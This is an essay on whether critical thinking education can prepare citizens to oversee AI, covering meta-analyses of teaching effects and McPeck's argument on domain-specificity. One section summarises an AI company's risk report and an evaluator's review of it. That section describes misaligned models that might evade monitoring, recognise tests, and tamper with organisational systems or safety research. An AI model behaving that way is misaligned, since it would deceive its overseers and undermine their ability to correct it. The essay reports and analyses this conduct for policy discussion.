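# Can critical thinking education produce a public able to oversee AI?

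## What overseeing AI asks of citizens, and what critical thinking training offers

Critical thinking is reasoned, reflective thinking aimed at deciding what to believe or do. Schools and universities in many countries teach it, as a separate course or within other subjects. Educators have long argued that a democracy needs voters who can tell a good argument from a bad one, and that argument now extends to artificial intelligence (AI). A handful of companies build the most capable AI systems, governments and employers use them, and many proposals for keeping AI in check assume that citizens can question all three. People usually look to education to produce such citizens.

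Democratic oversight of AI means that citizens and their representatives find out what developers, users and governments do with AI, judge it, and can change it. Researchers have studied critical thinking education for decades, but almost never with this oversight in mind.

### What ordinary people would have to do

Oversight gives an ordinary person roughly five tasks.

1. Voters choose between parties' AI policies. An election bundles AI with taxes, hospitals and everything else, so a voter needs a rough idea of what each party's plan would do and of how much it matters next to the rest.
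2. Anyone may answer a public consultation, in which a government asks for comments on a draft law or policy. The Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI commits its parties to seek public discussion of important questions that AI raises. Answering well means reading a document that officials wrote and replying to what is in it.
3. Some people sit on a citizens' panel: a group, usually chosen by lot, whose members hear from experts, deliberate and report. Panellists get time and briefing that the other tasks do not provide.
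4. People who meet a faulty or abusive system can report it. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 gives anyone with grounds to suspect a breach the right to complain to a national authority. To use that right, a person has to notice that an AI system shaped a decision, and to see that the decision was wrong and not merely unwelcome.
5. Everybody has to judge which experts and companies to believe.

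The last task is part of each of the other four. When one scientist calls a system safe and another calls it dangerous, neither a voter nor a panellist can rerun the tests, though a panellist can question both scientists.

### Who is counting on a capable public

On 30 November 2026 Andy Burnham, the UK prime minister, told a committee of the House of Commons that humans must always keep control of AI systems. In the official account, the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), he adds that AI's "future must be shaped by elected governments serving the public". Britain will use its 2027 chairmanship of the G20 group of large economies to seek a "Manchester Compact" with four guardrails. Under the compact, people should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in. Developers should be open with governments and the public about risks and report incidents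 quickly. Independent experts should be able to check that developers are managing the risks. The public should be able to feel confident that AI is a force for good.

The public's role in the compact is thus to hear about risks and feel confident, while experts do the checking. But that confidence amounts to oversight only if bad news would have reduced it, so people need some ability to tell bad news from good.

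The news citizens get about AI is hard to interpret because the government's own specialists are unsure. On a day he described as "the start of a new conversation about AI", Burnham quoted to the committee from a letter by the AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced AI models. According to the transcript that the MP Liam Byrne published in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (2026), the institute wrote that AI companies now use AI to build their next models and that how far this will go "is highly uncertain". The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reported the institute's finding that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work for more powerful systems.

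Public bodies have explicitly linked education about AI to citizenship. The EU's AI Act lists "democratic control" among the purposes of AI literacy, meaning knowledge of what AI systems are, what they can and cannot do, and how to use and question them. UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, includes "citizenship in the era of AI" among the competencies in its 2024 framework for students.

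People within the industry expect oversight from a narrower group. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, answered a critic in October 2026 by writing that "it benefits the public to have people whose job is to scrutinize" companies like his (reprinted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*). On this view, most citizens benefit from scrutiny without doing any themselves.

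### One claim a citizen might have to judge

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, regularly publishes assessments of the dangers they pose. Its *Risk Report* (2026) for August 2026 opens with misalignment, where an AI model pursues ends its developers did not intend. A misaligned model with wide access inside an organisation might tamper with the organisation's systems or decisions, for instance by altering the results of safety research, and so make a later catastrophe more likely. Anthropic rates this risk as low. Its previous report rated it "very low", according to a blogger's commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

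Anthropic makes its case in eight numbered claims. Much of the case depends on the first, that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to deliberately evade the checks Anthropic uses to monitor them. Anthropic has not observed severe misalignment across a model's behaviour generally, and if models cannot hide such misalignment, this is good evidence that it does not exist. For misalignment that appears only in particular circumstances, Anthropic argues that the expected harm is low and that its staff would probably contain it. Under "Limitations", it concedes that its models might be better at concealment, and might recognise tests more often, than it believes.

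In October, METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, published a response, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right about the low risk, mainly because the models could not yet do enough to cause a catastrophe. They put less weight on Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and thought the report fell far short of ruling out misalignment with confidence. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version also made them think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggests.

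Suppose a citizen hears about this exchange and wants to know whether to worry. It would take at least five things to find out.

Readers need background knowledge to interpret "low". The word applies to catastrophic harm from misalignment in a set of models that Anthropic had built by mid-July 2026, including one it had not released. It does not cover AI in general, job losses, or later models. A reader who does not know this can understand every sentence and still draw the wrong conclusion.

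Overseeing AI also takes reasoning. Anthropic and METR agree on the risk rating but give different reasons for it, and those reasons determine how long the rating will hold. If the risk is low because safeguards work, it can stay low as models improve, provided the safeguards keep up, but if it is low because the models are weak, it rises as they get stronger. Models are getting stronger quickly. METR's later *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) put the pace of improvement on well-specified tasks at about twice that of March 2024 to October 2025.

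An earlier review shows what careful reading can and cannot catch. In May, METR (2026) examined the section of Anthropic's February report on AI automating research and development. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its models were being used. METR objected that the sample was too small, that the framing and answer options were poor, and that Anthropic had counted one missing response as a negative one. Someone who had taken a decent statistics course might have raised the objection about sample size, but hardly anyone could find a miscounted response from a summary. METR also wrote that it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion on the report's evidence alone. It agreed because of its own tests of the model and the absence of public reports that the model had automated any key field. Even a reader with sound reasoning, given only the report, might well have reached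 a conclusion that METR thinks is wrong.

Citizens also need some way to check sources, for example to judge whether METR is independent. Jurkovic and colleagues disclose that Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it. They add that Anthropic redacted nothing, that they changed none of their conclusions during its publication review, and that their own work was "relatively lightweight" and drew only on Anthropic's internal report. Some of these details make the review more credible and others less, and most are lost when the review is summarized. Mowshowitz, whose newsletter covers AI in detail, headed a section "METR Questions Risk Report Methodology But Affirms Risk is Low". The heading is accurate, but someone who read only that would miss the point about weak models.

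Citizens need a motive to oversee AI as well as the ability, and the motive is easy to overlook. Anthropic's report is 186 pages long, and one citizen's opinion of it will almost certainly change nothing. The economist Anthony Downs argued in 1957 that voters in this position have good reason to stay uninformed, and even a person who could follow the whole argument may sensibly decide not to read it.

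Finally, citizens need access to the evidence, which schooling can't provide. For the assessment of research acceleration, METR could publish its overall conclusions, but Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative", saying that the material could help other AI developers go faster. That is a serious reason, since many people who worry about AI want its development to slow down, but it means readers have to take METR's word for its conclusions. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that evaluators should publish as much of their underlying evidence as they can, so that outsiders need to trust them only not to lie and can make the hard judgement calls themselves. Publication would also let outsiders judge the evaluators, making it harder for a company to get away with hiring friendly ones. However, the outsiders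 Cotra has in mind are mostly scientists. How much of this evidence ordinary readers could use depends on the knowledge and skills they bring to it.

### What critical thinking is, and how tests measure it

The definition at the head of this section follows Robert Ennis, an American philosopher of education. In 1962 Ennis defined critical thinking as the correct assessing of statements. His better-known definition, from the 1980s, is "reasonable, reflective thinking that is focused on deciding what to believe or do". The addition of "or do" makes it fit citizens better, since it covers actions such as voting and complaining to a regulator.

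The other standard definition came from an attempt to reach a consensus among experts. Between 1988 and 1989 the philosopher Peter Facione, working for the American Philosophical Association, questioned 46 experts, about half of them philosophers. He used the Delphi method, in which panel members answer in rounds and revise their answers after seeing what the others wrote. The 1990 report describes critical thinking as purposeful, self-regulatory judgement and lists six core skills: interpretation, analysis, evaluation, inference, explanation and self-regulation (checking one's own thinking). The panel also called the habits that go with these skills "the basis of a rational and democratic society".

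Researchers call those habits dispositions, meaning the inclination to think critically as distinct from the ability. Typical examples are inquisitiveness, open-mindedness and a willingness to reconsider. Most of the Delphi experts counted dispositions as part of critical thinking, while a minority wanted to use "critical thinking" only for the skills. The distinction matters for oversight because a citizen who is able to analyze Anthropic's argument critically may never feel inclined to do so.

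Most of the usual tests measure skills. Three are multiple-choice: the Watson-Glaser Critical Thinking Appraisal, which goes back to the 1920s; the Cornell Critical Thinking Tests, which Ennis helped to write; and the California Critical Thinking Skills Test, which Facione built on the Delphi list. The Ennis-Weir test asks for an essay in reply to a letter about a parking ban. The Halpern Critical Thinking Assessment presents everyday situations and asks people to answer first in their own words and then by choosing from a list. The California Critical Thinking Disposition Inventory is meant to measure dispositions. It is a questionnaire on which people rate how far they agree with statements about themselves, so it records how they see themselves, which may not match what they do.

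In one practice item for the Watson-Glaser test, a speaker reasons that, since time is short, it would be better to go by plane. The test taker has to decide which of several assumptions the speaker is making. The speaker assumes that flying takes less time than some other way of travelling, since otherwise the reasoning fails, and that a flight covers at least part of the route. The speaker mentions only time, so does not assume that flying is more convenient than the train.

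The same method works on Anthropic's argument that severe misalignment is unlikely because nobody has seen signs of it. The argument assumes that the signs would have been visible, and Anthropic states and defends this assumption as its opening claim. For the citizen, the whole difficulty is judging whether the assumption is true, which the test item does not require. A multiple-choice item puts everything the test taker needs on the page, so it requires no outside knowledge or source checking, and taking an exam is itself a reason to think carefully. Of the five things the citizen needed, the skills tests therefore measure only reasoning, and the dispositions questionnaire partly measures a second. Anyone who reads that a course "improved critical thinking" should ask which of these tests the researchers used.

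### How researchers report what training achieves

Different studies use different tests, so researchers convert their results to a common scale, the effect size. The version called $g$ is the average score of the trained group minus the average of the untrained group, divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual scores spread:

$$g = J \cdot \frac{\bar{x}_{\text{trained}} - \bar{x}_{\text{untrained}}}{s}$$

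Here $s$ is the standard deviation pooled across both groups, and $J$ corrects for small samples (it is about 0.99 with thirty students in each group).

If scores in both groups follow a bell curve with the same spread, a gain of 0.30 standard deviations ($g = 0.30$) moves the median student from the 50th to about the 62nd percentile of the untrained group. On a 34-question test with a standard deviation of five questions, that is a question and a half. A randomly chosen trained student would score higher than a randomly chosen untrained one about 58 times in 100.

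The importance of a 0.30 effect depends on what a society needs the training for. Suppose only a fifth of untrained people score high enough on a critical thinking test to follow an argument like Anthropic's. After training with $g = 0.30$, about 29 per cent would. That is a large gain for filling panels and watchdog groups, but in an electorate, where every vote counts the same, 71 per cent would still score too low.

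Most headline figures about critical thinking teaching come from meta-analyses, which statistically pool the results of many studies on one question. A meta-analysis averages the studies' effect sizes, giving more weight to the more precise studies, which are mostly the larger ones. Averaging reduces the effect of chance in single experiments, but it does not correct for bias in which studies are included. Such bias may well be present, because studies with positive results are more likely to be published, a distortion called publication bias.

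Publishing only significant results can make a course look much more effective than it is. Suppose many experiments each compare thirty trained students with thirty untrained ones, on a course whose true effect is 0.30. With groups that small, a result is statistically significant at the usual 5 per cent level only if the observed effect reaches about 0.52. If journals printed only significant results in favour of the course, every published study would report at least 0.52, and a meta-analysis of them would find an effect well above the true one. Real journals are less strict, so the actual distortion is probably smaller, but small studies that report large effects still deserve suspicion.

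Transfer means applying in one setting what was learned in another. Near transfer is between similar settings, as when a pupil who has practised finding hidden assumptions in advertisements finds one in a new advertisement. Far transfer is between dissimilar settings, as when the same person finds a hidden assumption in a company's risk report ten years later. For nearly everyone who learned critical thinking at school, judging a claim about AI would be far transfer.

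### Four views and the questions that divide them

People who have thought about how a public could become capable of this sort of judgement disagree, and most hold some form of one of four views.

Some hold that critical thinking is a general skill that schools can teach. On this view, pupils who learn to spot assumptions and weigh evidence will do so in any argument they meet, including arguments about AI. Others hold that good thinking depends on knowing the subject, a position called domain-specificity. They would say the reader of Anthropic's report fails because they don't know what monitoring can and cannot detect, and that no general course would teach them this.

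A more modest proposal is that a few checking habits are enough. The best known is lateral reading, which means leaving a source to see what others say about it. A citizen with this habit would skip most of the 186 pages, search for who had reviewed them, and find METR. The remaining view is that informed panels and watchdogs should do most of the oversight, while the wider public monitors them. Amodei's reply implies something close to this, and the guardrail about independent experts also fits it.

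The views part on five questions, and evidence bears on each of them.

- Does training carry over to problems it did not cover? The general-skill view needs a yes. The case for subject knowledge gains from a no.
- Do trained people use their skills on political questions, where they may have a side? A skilled person may also be skilled at defending what they already believe. This is a difficulty for every view that relies on individual judgement.
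- Does AI itself weaken or strengthen citizens' judgement? The tools people would oversee are increasingly the tools they think with, and someone might well ask Claude to summarise Anthropic's report on Claude.
- Can people who cannot judge the evidence choose whom to trust? Checking habits depend on it, and so do watchdogs, since a public that cannot tell a hard-hitting evaluator from a friendly one gains little from having both.
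- Can education systems deliver the training widely and soon enough? A course that works in thirty classrooms may not work in thirty thousand. Children who start school in 2026 will mostly not vote until the late 2030s, while the risk rating that METR reviewed covers models from a single summer.

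## The view that critical thinking is a general skill schools can teach

Edward Glaser, a psychologist who co-created the Watson-Glaser test, wrote in 1941 that 150 years of public schooling had made most Americans literate but had not produced enough citizens who could judge what they read. He had just run an experiment on teaching people to do so. Many educators still share the idea behind it, that judging claims is a skill that applies to any subject and that schools can teach directly.

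### Standards that hold in every field

Harvey Siegel, an American philosopher of education who defends this view, describes critical thinkers as people "appropriately moved by reasons" and argues that many bad reasons are bad in the same way whatever their subject. Someone who decides that one event caused another merely because it came first makes the same mistake in the form of the argument whether the topic is medicine, history or housing. On this view, a person who has learned to see the mistake in one field should be able to spot it in another.

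Suppose a town council starts using an AI system to sort housing applications, and a year later announces that complaints have halved. A citizen could ask whether something else explains the fall. Perhaps fewer people applied, or the council's new letters no longer explain how to complain. The council is also assuming, without saying so, that people whom the system treats badly notice and complain. If the council cites a survey of satisfied tenants, the citizen can ask how many tenants answered and who picked them, much as METR objected to the sample in Anthropic's survey. None of these questions requires knowing how the system works. Doctors ask the first one when a patient recovers after taking a remedy, and pupils can practise it on remedies long before they encounter a housing algorithm.

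Ennis does not think such questions are enough. In 1989 he accepted that critical thinking is always about something in particular and requires knowledge of it, but argued that general abilities exist alongside that knowledge. On his account, readers of Anthropic's risk report need to know what monitoring can detect, and they also need the habit of asking what an argument assumes, which schools can teach for all subjects. The philosopher John McPeck disagreed, arguing that thinking is always about some subject, so there is nothing general to teach.

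Diane Halpern, the American psychologist who devised the Halpern assessment, holds a more cautious version of this view, in which skills do not carry over to new subjects by themselves. Her 1998 model of teaching has four parts: willingness to think hard, practice in the skills, training in recognising the same problem in different settings, and the habit of monitoring one's own thinking. A student who has seen missing comparison groups only in drug trials may not notice that a report on policing lacks one, so the teacher has to give examples from many fields until the student looks for the underlying problem.

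Another argument for teaching general skills is that they stay useful for longer. Lessons about today's chatbots will be out of date by the time today's schoolchildren vote, but those voters will still need to know that a small or hand-picked sample proves little.

It is hard to dispute that the standards apply in every field. But whether people who learn them in one field apply them in others is a psychological question that arguments about logic cannot settle. Most of the experiments address the more basic question of whether teaching raises scores on critical thinking tests at all.

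### How the Abrami team pooled the experiments

The best-known attempts to combine the results of those experiments come from a team led by Philip Abrami at Concordia University in Montreal. Abrami, Bernard and colleagues (2008), in *Instructional Interventions Affecting Critical Thinking Skills and Dispositions*, searched education and psychology databases up to the summer of 2005 and found 3,720 candidate studies. Two researchers separately judged each candidate against fixed criteria. Among other things, a study had to measure the results of teaching against a comparison, and the teaching had to last at least three hours and involve learners aged six or older. The analysis covers 117 studies with 20,698 participants, and it includes 161 effects because some studies contained more than one comparison.

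The average effect was $g = 0.34$, but effects ranged from $-1.0$, where the trained group did far worse than the comparison group, to $+2.75$.

The team deliberately included studies with weak designs. Only 27 of the 161 effects came from true experiments, in which chance decides who gets the training. Another 74 came from quasi-experiments, which compare existing groups, such as two classes. The remaining 60 came from what the team called pre-experiments, which test a single group before and after a course, with no untrained group for comparison. Their results include any progress the students would have made without the course. That progress may be large, since *Does College Teach Critical Thinking?* (Huber and Kuncel, 2016) found that students improve substantially over a normal college experience. In the 2008 data, however, the average effect differed little between designs (0.31 to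 0.36), so the team pooled them all.

Abrami, Bernard and colleagues (2015), in *Strategies for Teaching Students to Think Critically*, extended the search to the end of 2009 and sorted the results more strictly. The team and much of the material are the same, so the 2015 analysis is better seen as an enlarged edition than as an independent check. In total, 684 studies met the criteria. The team began with 867 effects on general critical thinking skills and removed the less trustworthy ones in stages.

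1. They dropped 15 extreme results, those of 2.5 or more.
2. They compared the designs. Pre-experiments now gave 0.39, quasi-experiments 0.33 and true experiments 0.30, according to the breakdown in Clearing House Unterricht's *Critical Thinking as an Instructional Goal* (2023), a summary for teachers from the Technical University of Munich. The Abrami team dropped the pre-experiments, along with some other studies, such as those where they could not tell with confidence what the teaching had been. This left 425 effects.
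3. They dropped 84 effects that came from tests of unknown reliability, for instance tests that a teacher had written for the course. This left 341 effects from standardised tests such as the Watson-Glaser, with an average of $g = 0.30$.

The figure of 341 counts effects, although Clearing House Unterricht calls them studies. Two comparisons from one study may share teachers, classrooms and a control group, so 341 effects contain less information than 341 separate experiments would. The team partly allowed for this by giving less weight to a control group used in two comparisons.

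In 80 of the 341 comparisons, almost a quarter, the students who received the extra teaching did worse than the others. Chance produces some negative results when groups are small, but the team estimated that real differences between studies accounted for about 72 per cent of the variation. Students' ages, subjects, length of course and type of teaching did not fully explain these differences. A school that adopts a critical thinking programme therefore cannot assume it will get the average result.

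The table shows the 2015 results by outcome and by teaching method. The method rows cover general skills and include only effects where the trained group got more of that method than the comparison group.

| | Effects | Average $g$ |
|---|---|---|
| **Outcome** | | |
| General critical thinking skills | 341 | 0.30 |
| Critical thinking within the subject taught | 97 | 0.57 |
| Dispositions | 25 | 0.23 |
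| Knowledge of the subject itself | 140 | 0.33 |
| **Method** | | |
| Dialogue | 43 | 0.23 |
| Realistic problems | 22 | 0.25 |
| Dialogue and realistic problems | 45 | 0.32 |
| Dialogue, realistic problems and mentoring | 19 | 0.57 |

Dialogue here means learning through discussion, including debates and questions from the teacher. Realistic problems include case studies, simulations and role play. Mentoring means one-to-one work between a learner and someone more expert. One of the studies that combined all three involved distance-learning veterinary students. Some had structured online discussions, with comments from the instructor and one another, while others discussed the course without structure or guidance. The first group did better on the California skills test by 0.53.

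The 0.57 for the combined method is the most quoted result of the analysis and one of the least secure. It comes from 19 effects. The combination beat dialogue and realistic problems without mentoring by a just-significant margin ($z = 1.98$), and the team made many such comparisons, some of which would reach significance by chance. The figure also depends on raters' scores for how much of each method a study used, and the raters agreed less often on these scores than on anything else they coded. Mentoring alone gave no significant advantage.

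Ennis distinguished four types of critical thinking teaching. A general course teaches critical thinking by itself. Infusion teaches it within a subject and states the principles explicitly, while immersion teaches a subject in a thought-provoking way without stating them. A mixed course adds a separate strand on general principles to a subject course. The type of teaching seemed to matter a great deal in 2008, when mixed courses did best and immersion did worst, and the team concluded that schools have to make critical thinking an explicit aim. In the stricter 2015 data, the averages again ranged from 0.23 for immersion to 0.38 for mixed courses, but the differences were no longer statistically significant.

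Age made no significant difference either. The average effect was 0.37 for pupils up to 15 and about 0.25 for older pupils and undergraduates. For graduate students and adults it was 0.21, based on only 17 effects, and the team could not distinguish it from zero. Researchers have studied this last group least, though it includes most of the people who might oversee AI in the next decade.

### What the gains consist of

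The gain in critical thinking within the subject taught (0.57) is nearly twice the gain in general skills (0.30). This may be because people learn to think critically about particular subjects more easily than in general. But a test on the subject also matches the lessons more closely, which alone can make a gain look larger.

Anat Zohar and colleagues, for example, taught Israeli seventh-graders in biology lessons to isolate variables, test hypotheses and tell findings from conclusions. The pupils then took two tests written by the researchers, one on critical thinking in biology and one on critical thinking in general. They did better than the control group on both, by a large margin in biology. The biology test covered the skills they had practised, on similar material. The control group had also studied biology, but had not been taught these principles or seen that sort of question.

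Part of the gap between subject-specific and general thinking probably also comes from the tests. The effect size is the gain divided by the standard deviation of scores, and pupils' scores may vary less on a narrow test of a unit they have all just studied than on a broad test. A gain of three marks is an effect of 0.5 if the standard deviation is six marks, and 0.3 if it is ten. When the Abrami team kept only standardised tests of subject-specific thinking, the average effect fell from 0.57 to 0.40, though the lower figure comes from only 31 effects.

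The average effect on dispositions, 0.23 across 25 effects, is weak evidence that courses make people more inclined to question a company or a minister. It comes from questionnaires that students answer about themselves, and students who have just spent a term hearing about the value of open-mindedness know which answers look good.

Researchers mostly don't know how long the gains last. In 1985 Stephen Norris observed that there was hardly any evidence that teaching critical thinking has a long-term impact, although the case for teaching it depends on one. Thirty years later Abrami and colleagues wrote that the concern was still valid. The obstacles to long-term studies are mostly practical. Classes break up at the end of the year, and the pupils researchers can still find a year later are often not a typical sample. Schools may give the control classes the new lessons once the experiment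 is over, which ends the comparison. Much of the research consists of doctoral dissertations, whose deadlines limit long-term follow-up.

One of the exceptions, a 1991 study by Madonna Riesenmy and colleagues, measured long-term effects over only eight weeks. It involved 70 fourth- and fifth-graders in St Louis who had learned to play four roles while solving problems: one pupil defined the task, one planned, one monitored and one challenged. Some took a test straight away, others after four weeks and the rest after eight, and all three groups outscored the untrained pupils. That is encouraging, but a pupil who learns to question claims at 14 would have to retain the skill for years before first voting.

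Courses lasting a few hours to two days had an average effect of 0.66, compared with 0.23 for courses longer than a semester. The difference was not significant, and only 13 effects came from the shortest courses. Still, if teaching built up a lasting general skill, one would expect longer courses to have larger effects. Perhaps short courses teach a few techniques that students still remember when tested soon afterward.

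### Whether the underlying studies are sound

The newest studies the Abrami team reviewed date from 2009, so none of the participants had used a chatbot or been tested on anything like one. Research published since then is not much more conclusive.

Schoute and Alexander (2025), in *A Critical Analysis of Critical Thinking Interventions in Higher Education*, reviewed 45 studies of undergraduates published between 2010 and 2023. They planned a meta-analysis but abandoned it because most of the studies did not report effect sizes or the figures needed to calculate them. Eighteen of the studies were about nursing students, which limits what they can show about the general public. They also found that researchers often defined critical thinking in one way and measured it in another. Some defined it as a skill but measured the inclination to use it. Others set out to improve students' abilities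 but asked them how well they thought they reasoned, which people judge poorly. When those studies report that a course worked, this may mean only that students felt more confident afterwards.

An earlier review of college courses, Tiruneh and colleagues' *Effectiveness of Critical Thinking Instruction in Higher Education* (2014), concluded that the choice of test appeared to influence whether a course looked effective. It found no support for any particular teaching strategy as a way to help students acquire and transfer critical thinking.

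Reviews of schoolteaching have similar weaknesses. Oxman, Nsangi and colleagues (2025), in *The effects of teaching strategies on learning to think critically*, collected 326 systematic reviews to help them design lessons on health claims for secondary schools in East Africa. The reviews cover all kinds of teaching, and only 11 reported critical thinking as an outcome. Ninety-three per cent of the 326 did not assess the risk of bias in the studies they included, meaning the chance that the way a study was run pushed its result in one direction, for example because keen teachers volunteered for the new method and reluctant ones ended up in the control group. Oxman and colleagues rated the certainty of the evidence as moderate at best for the strategies most relevant to critical thinking, and as lower for more than half of them.

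By this standard the Abrami team did better than most. They compared study designs and excluded the weakest. The true experiments gave almost the same result as the quasi-experiments, which suggests that keen teachers do not fully explain the results. The team also searched for unpublished work, including dissertations, which reduces publication bias.

Their statistical check for publication bias is less reassuring than it sounds. It calculates how many missing studies with no effect it would take to bring the average down to a trivial level, which the team set at 0.10. If $k$ is the number of effects and $\bar{g}$ their average, the number is

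$$N = k \cdot \frac{\bar{g} - 0.10}{0.10}$$

For the 2008 data this gives $N = 161 \times 0.241 / 0.10 \approx 388$. It seems unlikely that 388 such studies went unpublished. But the formula uses the published average, which publication bias inflates, so more bias makes $N$ larger and the evidence look safer. A large $N$ makes it hard to believe that teaching has no effect at all, but it does not show that the true effect is 0.34.

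### Why some recent averages are near 1.0

Some newer meta-analyses report effects three or four times as large as the Abrami team's. Sa'idah, Jailani and colleagues (2026), in *Innovative Teaching Models and Critical Thinking in Mathematics and Statistics Education*, found an average effect of 1.03 across 19 studies of methods such as problem-based learning. Harapan, Setiawan and colleagues (2026), in *Does Inquiry-Based Learning Improve Students' Critical Thinking?*, found an average of 1.34 across 57 effects for inquiry-based learning, in which pupils ask questions, investigate and weigh the evidence themselves. An effect of 1.03 would move the median student to about the 85th percentile of the untrained group. If schools could routinely produce gains that large, the general-skill view would have strong support.

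Part of the explanation is what the control groups were doing, since an effect size measures the difference from them. Harapan and colleagues found that inquiry learning had an advantage of 1.53 over traditional, teacher-centred lessons, but only 0.78 when the control group was also learning actively, for instance through group work or projects. The same lessons would therefore appear about twice as effective in a country where teachers mostly lecture as in one where they don't. Forty of the 57 effects came from Indonesia. But even 0.78 is more than double the Abrami figure, so the choice of control group is not the only reason.

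The analyses also differ in how they treat extreme results. The Abrami team dropped every effect of 2.5 or more, which removed 15 out of 867. The same rule would have removed six of the 57 in the inquiry analysis, including one of 5.18. When Harapan and colleagues left out their three most unusual results, the average fell only to 1.29. In the mathematics analysis, a single study of a "flipped classroom", where students meet the material at home and work on problems in class, had an effect of 4.59. Its two groups of 34 students averaged 88 and 69 marks, with a standard deviation of about four marks in each, so hardly anyone in the control group can have done as well as the average student in the other. A teaching method very rarely produces a gap that large, but a test of something only one group has studied easily can. The simple average of the other 18 studies is 0.86.

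Small samples are a further reason for doubt. The studies in the inquiry analysis have only about 32 students in each group, so an effect has to reach about 0.5 to be significant, and 51 of the 57 effects do. This could be because inquiry learning works extremely well or because journals seldom publish failures. The smaller studies had larger effects, which fits the second explanation, though Harapan and colleagues point out that small studies can also have larger effects because they differ from large ones in other ways. Their analysis included only open-access journal articles, so it left out dissertations, where disappointing results are more often reported.

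Most of the studies in the inquiry analysis were also quasi-experiments that compared existing classes, and Harapan and colleagues used only the scores after the course. If one class was already ahead before the lessons, its lead counts as an effect of the teaching. Harapan and colleagues also suggest that tests researchers write to fit the lessons may show larger gains than standardised tests, which the Abrami team required.

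Readers cannot always rely on meta-analysts to catch errors in the original studies. In the mathematics analysis, one trained group averages 13.2 marks with a standard deviation of 28.13, seven times that of its control group. This may be a misplaced decimal point. With 2.813 instead, the study's effect would rise from 0.19 to about 1.1, so the mistake, if it is one, lowered the analysis's average effect. Pellegrini, Pigott and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the Methodological Quality of Education Intervention Meta-Analyses*, examined 247 meta-analyses of school achievement. They found that few had published a plan in advance or shared their data, and that the meta-analyses seldom used the statistical methods experts recommend. Their sample covered school subjects, but there is little reason to expect higher standards in work on critical thinking.

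An effect near 1.0 is best understood as the gain on a test that closely matches the lessons, taken soon after them, compared with a class that mostly listened. For planning how to prepare the public to question AI, 0.30 is a better starting estimate, and the effect after several years will probably be smaller.

### What defenders can reply

The modest figure may be more impressive than it looks. Only 44 of the 341 effects came from courses in critical thinking alone. The other 297 came from teaching within a subject such as nursing, history or chemistry, yet the students improved on a standardised test of general reasoning unrelated to those subjects. This shows some transfer, which McPeck's position makes hard to explain, and it is good evidence against the claim that nothing general can be taught. It is weaker evidence that citizens could learn to judge a risk report, because multiple-choice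 questions about spotting assumptions closely resemble what students have just practised in a course on spotting assumptions.

Defenders can also argue that the comparisons are too harsh. The Abrami team reported that control groups sometimes received some critical thinking teaching. Where that happened, the measured effect is the difference between more teaching and less, so it understates what the whole course achieved. The team also reported that papers often described their lessons vaguely, so nobody can say how large the understatement is. The inquiry studies have the opposite problem, because their control groups were mostly in traditional lessons.

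Another reply is that schools have hardly tried. In a 1997 survey of teachers at 66 Californian colleges and universities, 89 per cent said that teaching critical thinking was important, but only 9 per cent thought they were doing it regularly. In the 2008 analysis, gains were largest where instructors had special training and smallest where a course merely listed critical thinking among its aims. The average across such courses reflects ordinary practice, and good practice could plausibly do better. But the best evidence for how much better is the 0.57 from 19 effects, which depends on one-to-one mentoring, and that is expensive for schools to provide.

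Halpern's version of the view offers the most ambitious reply. If students do not use their skills in new fields, she can say that their teachers did not teach for transfer, giving too few examples from too few subjects and never pointing out the common structure. Many courses probably do have this fault, but the reply can excuse any failure, since one can always say that the course was not good enough. To test her view properly, researchers would have to name the course in advance, have someone else write the test, set it on a subject the lessons never covered, and wait at least a year before giving it. Little existing research comes near this. Of the 326 reviews that Oxman and colleagues collected, only 26 reported any measure of transfer.

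## The view that good thinking depends on knowing the subject

When trained students fail to use their skills in a new field, Halpern can blame the course. John McPeck, a philosopher of education at the University of Western Ontario, offered the simpler explanation that they do not know enough about the field. In *Critical Thinking and Education* (1981) he went further and argued that there is no general skill of critical thinking for a course to teach. Most of the philosophers who replied rejected this argument, but psychologists have since defended a more modest version with better evidence.

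### McPeck's argument, step by step

Richard Paul, who directed a centre for critical thinking in California, wrote a long attack on McPeck's book. *McPeck's Mistakes* (Paul, 1985) quotes the book's central passage, and McPeck's reply, *Paul's Critique of Critical Thinking and Education* (McPeck, 1985), supplies some of the argument's missing steps. The argument below combines the two.

1. Thinking is always about something in particular, never about "everything in general". McPeck regards this as true simply because of what "thinking" means.
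2. Fields differ in what they count as a good reason. A critical mathematician has a different kind of knowledge and skill from a critical historian.
3. Thinking critically about something takes more than a minimal understanding of it, because the thinker has to judge it and not merely have it in mind.
4. So no single skill of critical thinking exists, only many different ones that belong to different kinds of problem.
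5. So teaching critical thinking as a separate subject is "both conceptually and practically empty".

McPeck wanted schools to encourage critical thinking by teaching their ordinary subjects in a way that shows pupils how each one works and rewards them for arguing. He thought a broad education of this kind was the best available preparation for citizens who have to judge questions such as disarmament or pollution, though he conceded that it would be incomplete and fallible.

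### Which premises survive

McPeck's opening premise, that thinking is always thinking about something, is true but proves much less than he needs. Paul points out that writing and speaking are always about something too, yet hardly anyone concludes that general courses in them are nonsense. Martin Davies, of the University of Melbourne, parodies McPeck's sentence in *Critical thinking and the disciplines reconsidered* (2013) by replacing "thinking" with "printing". Printing is always printing something in particular, but that is no reason to deny that there is anything general to say about it.

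McPeck gave two answers. The first was that thinking is a different concept from writing, since some people can think but cannot write. That is true, but he needed a difference that stops people from separating general techniques of thinking from particular subjects, as they can with writing. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Critical Thinking*, he never supplied one. The second was that most of the work in writing well lies in understanding the subject. This is more persuasive, but it still leaves some of the work outside the subject, and general courses teach that part.

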